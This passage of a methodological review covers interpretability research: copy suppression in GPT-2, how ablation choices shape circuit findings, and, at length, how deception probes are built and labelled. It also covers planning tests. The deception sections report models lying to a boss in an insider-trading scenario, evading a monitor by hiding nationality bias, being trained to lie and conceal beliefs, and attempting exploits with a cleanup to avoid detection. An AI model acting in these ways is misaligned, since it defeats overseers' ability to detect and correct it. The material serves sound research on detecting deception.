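*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training data. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also already appeared, so the head lowers that logit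 too. The label "negative name mover" was accurate for that task only because the words the model copied there were all names.

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the predictions the head improved most. In 80% of those they sampled, earlier parts of the model had predicted a word already in the text, and the head attended to that word and lowered its logit. They then examined the head's parameters, which determine what it would suppress if it attended to any given token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten the head would suppress most.

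Finally, they measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text copy suppression explains. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and recorded how far the model's predictions moved, D_kept. They compared this with D_deleted, the distance the predictions moved when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_deleted

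Both distances are KL divergences, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If copy suppression were all the head did, D_kept would be zero and the share would be 100%. The measured share was 76.9%.

The new label is better mainly because it works outside the task that produced the old one. Other researchers had found heads that suppress the continuation of a repeated sequence, which McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads. Head 10.7 ranks first in GPT-2 small both for this behaviour and for suppressing names, so one description can replace two. The evidence from the parameters also does not depend on the choice of prompts. The label helps explain why disabling the name movers did so little damage. Without them, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less and the score recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the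 recovery to these heads.

Copy suppression is a broader description than name moving but, unlike Price and Friston's "sensorimotor integration", it is still specific enough to be proved wrong. It would have been wrong if the head had no effect on most repeated words or made them more likely.

About a quarter of the head's effect remains unexplained, and the 76.9% figure depends on what counts as copy suppression. For instance, McDougall and colleagues preserved the head's response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly. They also do not know why training produces such a head. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from an overconfident model into an underconfident one, so someone could reasonably call it a calibration head, though the improvement in calibration may be incidental. "Copy suppression" describes what the head does to words in a text, which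 other researchers can check without settling what the head is for.

### Where does a circuit end?

The boundary problem is the question of what belongs to a mechanism and what merely supports it. Neuroscientists face it when they choose a control condition, and interpretability researchers face it when they choose what to substitute for the activity they remove. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it carries, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average on the contrast prompts keeps that information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They recommend zeros to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to write a name, and averages to those who want only the choice between names.

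They repeated the test behind the 87% figure with small changes. The score rose when they disabled connections between heads rather than the heads themselves. It fell when they took the replacement activity from a single contrast prompt instead of an average. Some combinations of choices gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues might have settled on a different circuit if they had started with one of these methods.

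Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

2.5 / 2.5 = 100%

Working out a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives

(75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The second method also gives a much higher figure for the real circuit. Scores on individual sentences vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many sentences.

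Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny model that researchers had built from a known program, so the correct circuit should have been clear. At each position in a string of characters, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of the model's connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three automated search methods appeared to fail when they did not recover that circuit in full. Those methods use activity from other inputs, and when Miller and colleagues used the same replacement to define the correct circuit, all three methods found it perfectly. At least in a model this small, the search has a definite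 answer once researchers have specified the question, including how they replace a connection's activity.

The kind of component researchers search also limits which circuits they can find. Wang and colleagues searched only attention heads and left the model's blocks of neurons running. Disabling all those blocks after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are at most the attention part of the mechanism.

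Researchers also have to decide how large a circuit should be, because search methods usually rank components or connections by importance and need a cut-off. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports most of its results for the top 5% of connections. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models handle the difference between living and non-living things, increased the number of connections and compared circuits at the point where they reached 85% faithfulness. A different cut-off would add or remove components that contribute little.

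The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it searched for a circuit for each template separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* compared 136 pairs of variants within tasks, and in seven of them neither variant's circuit worked for the other. It also ran a search on an equal mixture of prompts from two tasks, which returned a single circuit made up mostly of connections from the two tasks' separate circuits. Such a search takes the grouping of the prompts as given, so finding one circuit is weak evidence that the prompts belong together.

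Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that circuit discovery establishes an effect "for the chosen ablation, not yet a unique localisation". This finding is useful, and researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. But they mislead readers when they leave out the experimental details and write about "the circuit for" a task.

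### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, a list of circuits would tell researchers little about the model as a whole. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) therefore tested whether a second task uses the heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. They used GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, and first confirmed that it has a similar circuit for the sentences about names. In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil.

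Each circuit consists of the top 2% of attention heads for its task. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" in the names task, "pencil" in the colours task), and mover heads copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in how the model uses the repetition. In the names task, inhibition heads signal which word the mover heads should avoid, while in the colours task three other heads signal which object the question is about.

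Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit in GPT-2 small for judging whether one number is greater than another shares essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the names circuit. But they admit that they have no exact way to measure overlap, and the 78% depends on the 2% threshold.

They also tested whether the shared heads work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right and always chooses one of the three colours listed, so its difficulty is choosing among them. The inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over several colours. When the researchers forced these heads, and one negative mover head, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

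The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect on the mover heads, because Merullo and colleagues used the right answers to decide where the edited heads should attend. They did not edit the mover heads, yet those heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. Neuroscientists who find the same patch of cortex active in the stop-signal and Simon tasks can rarely run a test like this.

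Merullo and colleagues describe the shared part as a general means of choosing among alternatives in the prompt, which fits both tasks better than "indirect object identification" does. The word "inhibition" here means only that some heads reduce other heads' attention to a word. This gives no reason to think that GPT-2 has the capacity psychologists study with the stop-signal task.

### Would a random network give the same result?

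In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some voxels appeared to respond because the researchers had not corrected for the number of voxels they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its demonstration used BERT, an older Google language model, with random parameters instead of trained ones. When this random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, its activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could use that activity to predict this with some success.

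A standard statistical correction would remove correlations like these, but not all false findings, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends comparing the network with a null model, a system that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. The simplest null model is the same network with random parameters. When researchers apply this test to probes, some findings disappear and many of the remaining effects become much smaller.

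A simple null model for a circuit is a random set of connections of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that random circuits scored between 0 and 0.004 in five models, so the circuits it discovered were clearly better than chance. In the animacy study, real circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random ones. But *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests, so a circuit that scored 0.2 there would be little or no better than chance.

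Researchers can also check whether they find the same circuit twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit searches on prompts drawn at random, with repeats, from the original set. It compared the results by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561. For two circuits of 100 connections each, that means sharing about 72:

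72 / (100 + 100 − 72) ≈ 0.56

Circuits in larger models were less stable, which is a concern because the models people now use are far larger than any in these experiments.

Later results are more encouraging. The animacy study searched each of four models with three different sets of prompts, and the circuits it found had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. *Demystifying Variance* introduced a search method that was at least as consistent as a standard one, with similar faithfulness. Some variation may remain however good the method is, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, like the name movers and their backups. Two searches could return different but adequate circuits.

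These checks guard against chance findings but don't show whether a circuit has the right label, just as scanning new people prevents double dipping but doesn't show what a brain region does. Wang and colleagues could find the same heads every time they searched with new sentences from their templates and still not know whether the model identifies indirect objects or names that appear once. *The Dead Salmons* treats this kind of gap between what researchers measure and what they claim as a separate failure from statistical error.

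### From where to what

Interpretability researchers have themselves compared their field with neuroscience. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise many studies for treating the location of a component as an explanation of a mechanism. The researchers show that a neuron or circuit affects a behaviour, but not how it works. In one case, researchers had located layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but editing those layers did not reliably change the fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers misjudged what the layers do because they lacked a step-by-step account of how the model recalls a fact.

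Neuroscience has had the same difficulty. According to Vilas and colleagues, neuroscientists knew which brain circuits are involved in speech long before they had a good idea of what each part does, and they made progress once they had hypotheses about the steps that speech processing requires. Vilas and colleagues want interpretability researchers to propose such steps too, and cite Wang and colleagues' circuit as a good example. They doubt that studying a network from the bottom up without a theory avoids the problem, since a researcher still has to choose which components to examine and which behaviours to record.

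*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes causal relevance (whether changing a component affects the behaviour) from causal role (what the component contributes). In one of its examples, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing immediately. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers at first but then recovers. Part of the effect of brief silencing comes from the sudden disturbance to other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the disruption doesn't show that the region is necessary for song. Disabling a head in a language model can lead to the opposite error, because other heads may compensate at once and make the disabled head seem less important than it is.

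Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers say what operation they think a component performs, then find an intervention whose result would depend on whether that account or a rival one is right. Disabling head 10.7 raises the score on the sentences about Mary and John, but this would happen whether the head suppresses only names or any word the model is about to copy. To tell these apart, researchers needed text like "All's fair in love and", where the word to suppress is not a name.

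## Can a detector of deception be tested without already knowing which cases are deception?

Copy suppression is something an attention head does to words, and anyone can check which words a text contains. Deception is harder to check because it depends on what the speaker believes and what they want the listener to believe, and a transcript may not show either. Researchers want to detect it from a language model's internal activity because a model that deceived people skilfully might give no sign of it in its output. But to find out whether a detector works, they have to try it on cases they already know to be deceptive or honest.

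### How a deception probe is built and scored

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built some of the best-known deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They tried three sources of labelled training examples, which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*:

- The model processes a scientific fact after an instruction to be honest, and the same fact after an instruction to be dishonest. The fact is true both times.
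- The model processes short role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- The model processes the question "Are you being deceptive?" followed by "Yes" or by "No", and the difference in activity between the two answers serves as the probe.

With the instructions and the role-play, the probe is a logistic regression, which turns the activity at a token into a number between 0 and 1:

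p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the vector of activity, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the examples labelled deceptive and close to 0 on the others. Researchers score a whole response by combining the values for its tokens.

They then test the probe in new situations. In one, a language model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

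A probe produces scores, so someone has to choose the score at which it flags a response as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set this threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of honest responses, and reported that it then flagged at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe flagged 73.2% of deceptive responses.

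If deception is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are deceptive. The probe would catch about 7 of them but also flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Poldrack raised the same problem of low priors for brain scans. The calculation also assumes that the labels behind the 73.2% detection rate are correct.

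### Where the labels come from

A detector can be tested without a person reading every transcript. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which GPT-4o judged each response to be honest, ambiguous or deceptive. The researchers discarded the ambiguous responses. But someone still had to decide what GPT-4o should count as deceptive, and a detection rate on such data shows how often the probe agrees with that decision.

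Two reasonable labelling methods can label the same answer differently. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, uses a model's consistent answers to related questions to infer what it believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. In one scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents there. The assistant admitted that the staff knew of rodents but made up reassuring details about where they were. MASK's procedure labelled the answer honest because it checked only whether the assistant had lied about what the staff knew, while a language model that read the whole transcript labelled it a lie.

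The labels used to train a deception probe often come from the instructions given to the model, which it may not follow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples in one dataset may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer even though the prompt told it to lie. A probe trained on these examples could learn to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie.

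Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who found the mislabelled church scenario, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of reliable labels is the main obstacle to progress. Chughtai also helped build the probes described above. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This definition requires beliefs and goals, so a model that repeats a common error does not qualify. The paper also excludes flattery, because developers can measure it in a model's output and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it was being measured.

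### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

Smith and colleagues separate strategic deception from simpler kinds by adapting a scheme for animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986. A stick insect, for example, deceives predators passively by looking like a twig, and it cannot stop doing so.

A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. Its owner has acquired a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues call this conditioned deception, and suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on whining, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like the dog, since nothing suggests that it wants Alice to believe anything.

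A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and would act differently if the opponent had seen the cards. This is complex or tactical deception. A model would be doing the same if it failed a test because it had worked out that a low score would get it released.

Only deception like the poker player's is strategic. If a test set mixes strategic deception with conditioned responses, a perfect detector of strategic deception could score poorly because it ignores the conditioned responses, and a detector of conditioned responses could score well.

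### Three ways to mislabel a transcript

Smith and colleagues' first labelling problem is telling a strategy from a reflex. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been working out how to hide its reasons each time, or have acquired a reflex of describing some people harshly. The summaries would look the same either way, but Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

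The second problem is role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered that it was, and described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face a mask of calm. MASK scores this answer as dishonest. But it reads like fiction, and a novelist whose character lies is not deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like MASK's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, which gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha.

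The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it claimed to be Qwen. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. The same request nearly always made Gemini drop the role after a MASK prompt, and it also worked when Gemini had been told to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its answer was honest, although anyone who knows that it is Gemini might call it a lie.

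### Looking for falsehoods instead of intent

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these problems. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. A detector for them might also expose a deceptive model, because investigators could question the model afterwards and check its answers with the detector.

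The labelling problems return in a new form, however. A model can produce a false sentence by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. A detector of falsehoods would also miss people or models that mislead with true statements. For example, someone who has eaten the last slice of cake might truthfully say, "I've been out all afternoon." Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three models and found that some reliably deceive without saying anything false.

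To detect a statement that a model knows is false, researchers also have to find out what the model believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two ways of doing this. The first, which followed a method by Azaria and Mitchell, trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts they had not seen. On negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training set raised this to only 53–60%.

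The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. More varied training data would help, but researchers can train only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be widely accepted. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would fit the labels as well as one that detects truth.

The other method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It gives the probe a sentence and its negation, and penalises the probe's two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, by

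(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second is small when one output is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one also has a penalty of zero, regardless of which sentences are true. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the probes mostly learned something like this, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

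Even an accurate probe might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can make good forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice, but his uncle neither believes those forecasts nor invests on the basis of them. They adopt three conditions from Harding for calling a pattern of activity a representation of truth: the pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence mainly for the first condition. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it, or vice versa.

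This does not show that language models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think that keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text, and they leave the question to further experiments. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that some truth probes generalize poorly because they track the model's own judgement, which can differ from the facts.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by defining a lie as any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning whatever it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Other researchers can check this label by asking the model again. The definition applies even in role-play, so a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying. Von Klinski and colleagues accept this because users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. That makes sense for a safety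 tool, but the label doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive.

### Written reasoning and trained liars

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, researchers can label the case deceptive with little doubt, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But if researchers label only these cases as deceptive, they mislabel as honest every deception that the model does not spell out. They also cannot tell whether their detector responds to deception or to sentences about deception. Future models might plan without writing anything down, or write in a code that people cannot read.

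Researchers can also fine-tune a model to lie, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Fine-tuning changes what a model says, but not necessarily what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might say it as a reflex, which the post accompanying *Did you lie?* compares to a sneeze. Researchers can instead implant a belief first, by training the model on invented documents that treat a claim as true, and then train it to lie about that claim. This works only sometimes, and they still have to check that the model holds the belief, as with any other model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't rely on asking it.

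Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 of their own. One, trained to believe that the user is a woman, denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its chain of thought, it states that it knows and should deny it. When the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, "allée". This is valuable evidence of the belief because the translation depends on it, even though the user didn't ask about it.

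They scored four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. When a prompt had told the model to lie, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the two other detectors that do not read the chain of thought typically scored 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, with that probe at 0.52. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie.

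That last result follows partly from the study's design, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs. They note that the circularity is general, since "demonstrating an alternative belief is itself a form of lie detection". Researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can already detect, which favours detectors that work like that method. By Francken and colleagues' standard, the circle is vicious for the detector that reads the chain of thought, because the same evidence was used to build its test. It is less of a problem for the probes, which use other evidence and could have succeeded. One probe did well when a prompt produced the gender behaviour and badly when training produced it, so fine-tuning itself seems to have disrupted that probe.

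### Cases in the wild and the hope of generalization

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as agents, for example by running software. When a model contradicts itself in conversation, it is unclear which statement it believes, whereas an agent can say one thing and do another. But real incidents are messy and leave more explanations to rule out. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived people strategically outside contrived tests. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the AI Security Institute on AI systems manipulating real people to advance the systems' objectives. Researchers therefore now have better cases to study, but they still have to establish why each system acted as it did.

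The remaining workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that, without labelled examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether this works, though they do not predict that it will fail. A developer would want such a test before halting a release because of a detector's result.

Studies from 2026 show that probes transfer unevenly between simpler settings. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in character, for example as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. In the first test on one of these models, all the false answers followed a persona prompt and all the true ones followed an ordinary prompt. The role-play probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 and the instruction probe 0.86. When both kinds of answer followed the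 same persona prompt, the role-play probe's score fell to 0.82 and the instruction probe's to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The researchers' own probe, whose training data included true answers that disobeyed an instruction, scored 0.98 in both tests.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind of example together worked on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular types of deception, but the matching probe was among the three best for its own type in only 8 of 16 cases. Some types set off many of the probes, which may mean that they share a signal.

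The most striking success is in *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The lies were prompted, though, so the probe may have learned what instructions to lie have in common across languages. *Rift* ruled out prompt length as an explanation by making the honest prompts as long as the lying ones, but the same control gave mixed results across model families.

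These successes are evidence that models represent something shared by many of the cases researchers call lies, but they do not show that it is an intention to deceive. A probe trained on every kind of example also needs correct labels for every kind, including the strategic ones, which researchers find hardest to label.

### Reading intent from a feature

Some laboratories already use such signals to examine their models. Developers often publish a system card, which describes how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reported that its evaluations included interpretability tools for the first time. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of that card, the tools identified features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion"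 and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

*Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes how Anthropic used these features. An automated system sampled the model's transcripts during training and flagged those where a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reported that the research "shows AI can hide intent".

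Inferring a hidden intent from an active feature is a reverse inference, and its strength depends on how often the feature is active when nobody is deceiving anyone. Researchers commonly name a feature after the texts in which it is most active, so a feature called "strategic manipulation" might also be active when a model writes a spy story or warns a user about a fraudulent email. Using the 99th percentile as a threshold does not solve this problem. If researchers calculate it from the same transcripts they are checking, about 1 in 100 will exceed it even if every transcript is honest.

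*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study on the LessWrong forum, shows how wording can affect the result. It examined a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive, and found 43 features whose activity differed between answers that concealed something and answers that confessed it. Comparison with the original model suggested that training had created some of these differences and strengthened others that reflected language patterns the model already had. A denial and a confession use different words, so some features would differ between them regardless of any intent to deceive.

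Before treating a feature's activity as evidence of deceptive intent, researchers would need to measure it in honest transcripts on the same subjects, including stories and warnings about manipulation. They would also need to suppress the feature and check that the model misleads people less while still discussing manipulation normally. They would need some cases where evidence other than the feature shows that the model was deceiving someone. Anthropic did part of this by estimating which features affected the output and examining what the model did in the flagged transcripts. TechRadar reports that the model attempted exploits and designed a "cleanup to avoid detection". The cleanup is much better evidence of concealment than the feature is, although the feature may have helped researchers find it.

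### Changing what the target knows

The sceptical owner in the dog example suggests a test that needs no access to a model's internal activity. Smith and colleagues recommend counterfactual prompts, which change one part of a scenario to see whether the behaviour changes. In the insider-trading scenario, researchers could add a line in which the boss mentions having read the messages that contained the tip. If the bot had been denying that it had inside information in order to mislead the boss, it would no longer have a reason to do so. If it still denies having the information just as often, the denial looks more like a reflex.

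Researchers can test whether the bot's denials depend on what the boss knows by observing its behaviour, without relying on the original label or the probe. This removes one part of the circularity. They could then use the result to choose better test cases and see whether the probe's score falls when the bot stops trying to mislead.

Counterfactual prompts help much less with the problem of role-play. A model writing a story about a clever trader will also make the trader confess when the boss has seen the evidence, because a clever trader would. The test can therefore distinguish strategic deception from a learned habit, but not from role-played deception. A new prompt may also change the model's beliefs, or the model may treat it as a new instruction.

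Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in treating a belief as something we attribute to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so if we know any two of the three, we can often work out the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety. Researchers who study language models are often unsure of both the model's beliefs and its desires, so several combinations may explain why it denies something. More varied tests, especially ones where the model can act, would rule out some of these explanations, though more than one might remain.

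### Is it enough for a detector to be useful?

A deception detector might be useful even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, rather than to lying itself. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope. Such a detector could help investigators decide which transcripts to read. They can test it by comparing how much misbehaviour they find with and without it, and they don't need to agree on what the model believed.

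Smith and colleagues propose a similar test using games in which players sometimes gain by lying. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is providing useful information. This test doesn't require anyone to label lies, but the information might not be about lying. In Werewolf, a party game in which some players have secret roles and need to lie about them, a detector could succeed by recognising who is a werewolf. Testing it in several games would make this less likely.

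These tests avoid circular reasoning by replacing the psychological label with a result that anyone can count. This is enough to justify using the detector as an aid, but it does not establish what the detector responds to. The tests therefore cannot support what Cooney and colleagues call the strong hope of being able to say, for example, that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

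Investigators could come to trust a deception detector as people came to trust thermoscopes, by checking that it agrees with what they already know, in this case from actions such as a cleanup. It is harder to trust the detector on a model that has behaved well in every test. If it raises an alarm, investigators will have no misbehaviour to compare it with and will have to judge whether this model is enough like the ones that were caught.

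## Does a causal definition settle whether a language model plans?

Researchers who study planning in language models may be able to avoid the labelling problem that affects deception detectors. They can specify what a plan would have to cause inside the model, then intervene to test whether anything there has that effect, without needing a set of examples that everyone agrees are planned.

### The carrot couplet

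In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise the second line, choosing each word in turn and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that led to it.

The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line of a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had begun the second. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit" (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026). The words before the rhyme changed too, since a comparison with "like" suits a rabbit better than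 a habit.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) considers another of the interventions to be the sharpest evidence. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green" at each position in the text in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, they injected a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

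However, they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the model often had none. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because both the model and the program that picked out its features are private.

### What would a plan have to do?

On the weakest definition, a model is planning if a probe can read a later word from its present activity. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this definition with the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict which number the model will write five places later, but the model doesn't need a plan to write it.

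The causal definition has two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. For example, when writing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But this is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

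Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already proposed a slightly different causal test. They look for a feature that favours a word the model has not yet written. To count as planning, subtracting the feature must change the next word, change at least one word between it and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the future word, they call it improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the future word is already in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

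They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with roughly two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found nothing in the model that passed their test. Features that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The model therefore seems to have improvised a good rhyme, and a researcher could not have learned this by reading the poem.

The same model passed the test on some programming tasks, though these results are harder to interpret. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. A feature favouring "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without giving a rule. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1". But the feature might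 instead have represented the instruction to sort by the second item.

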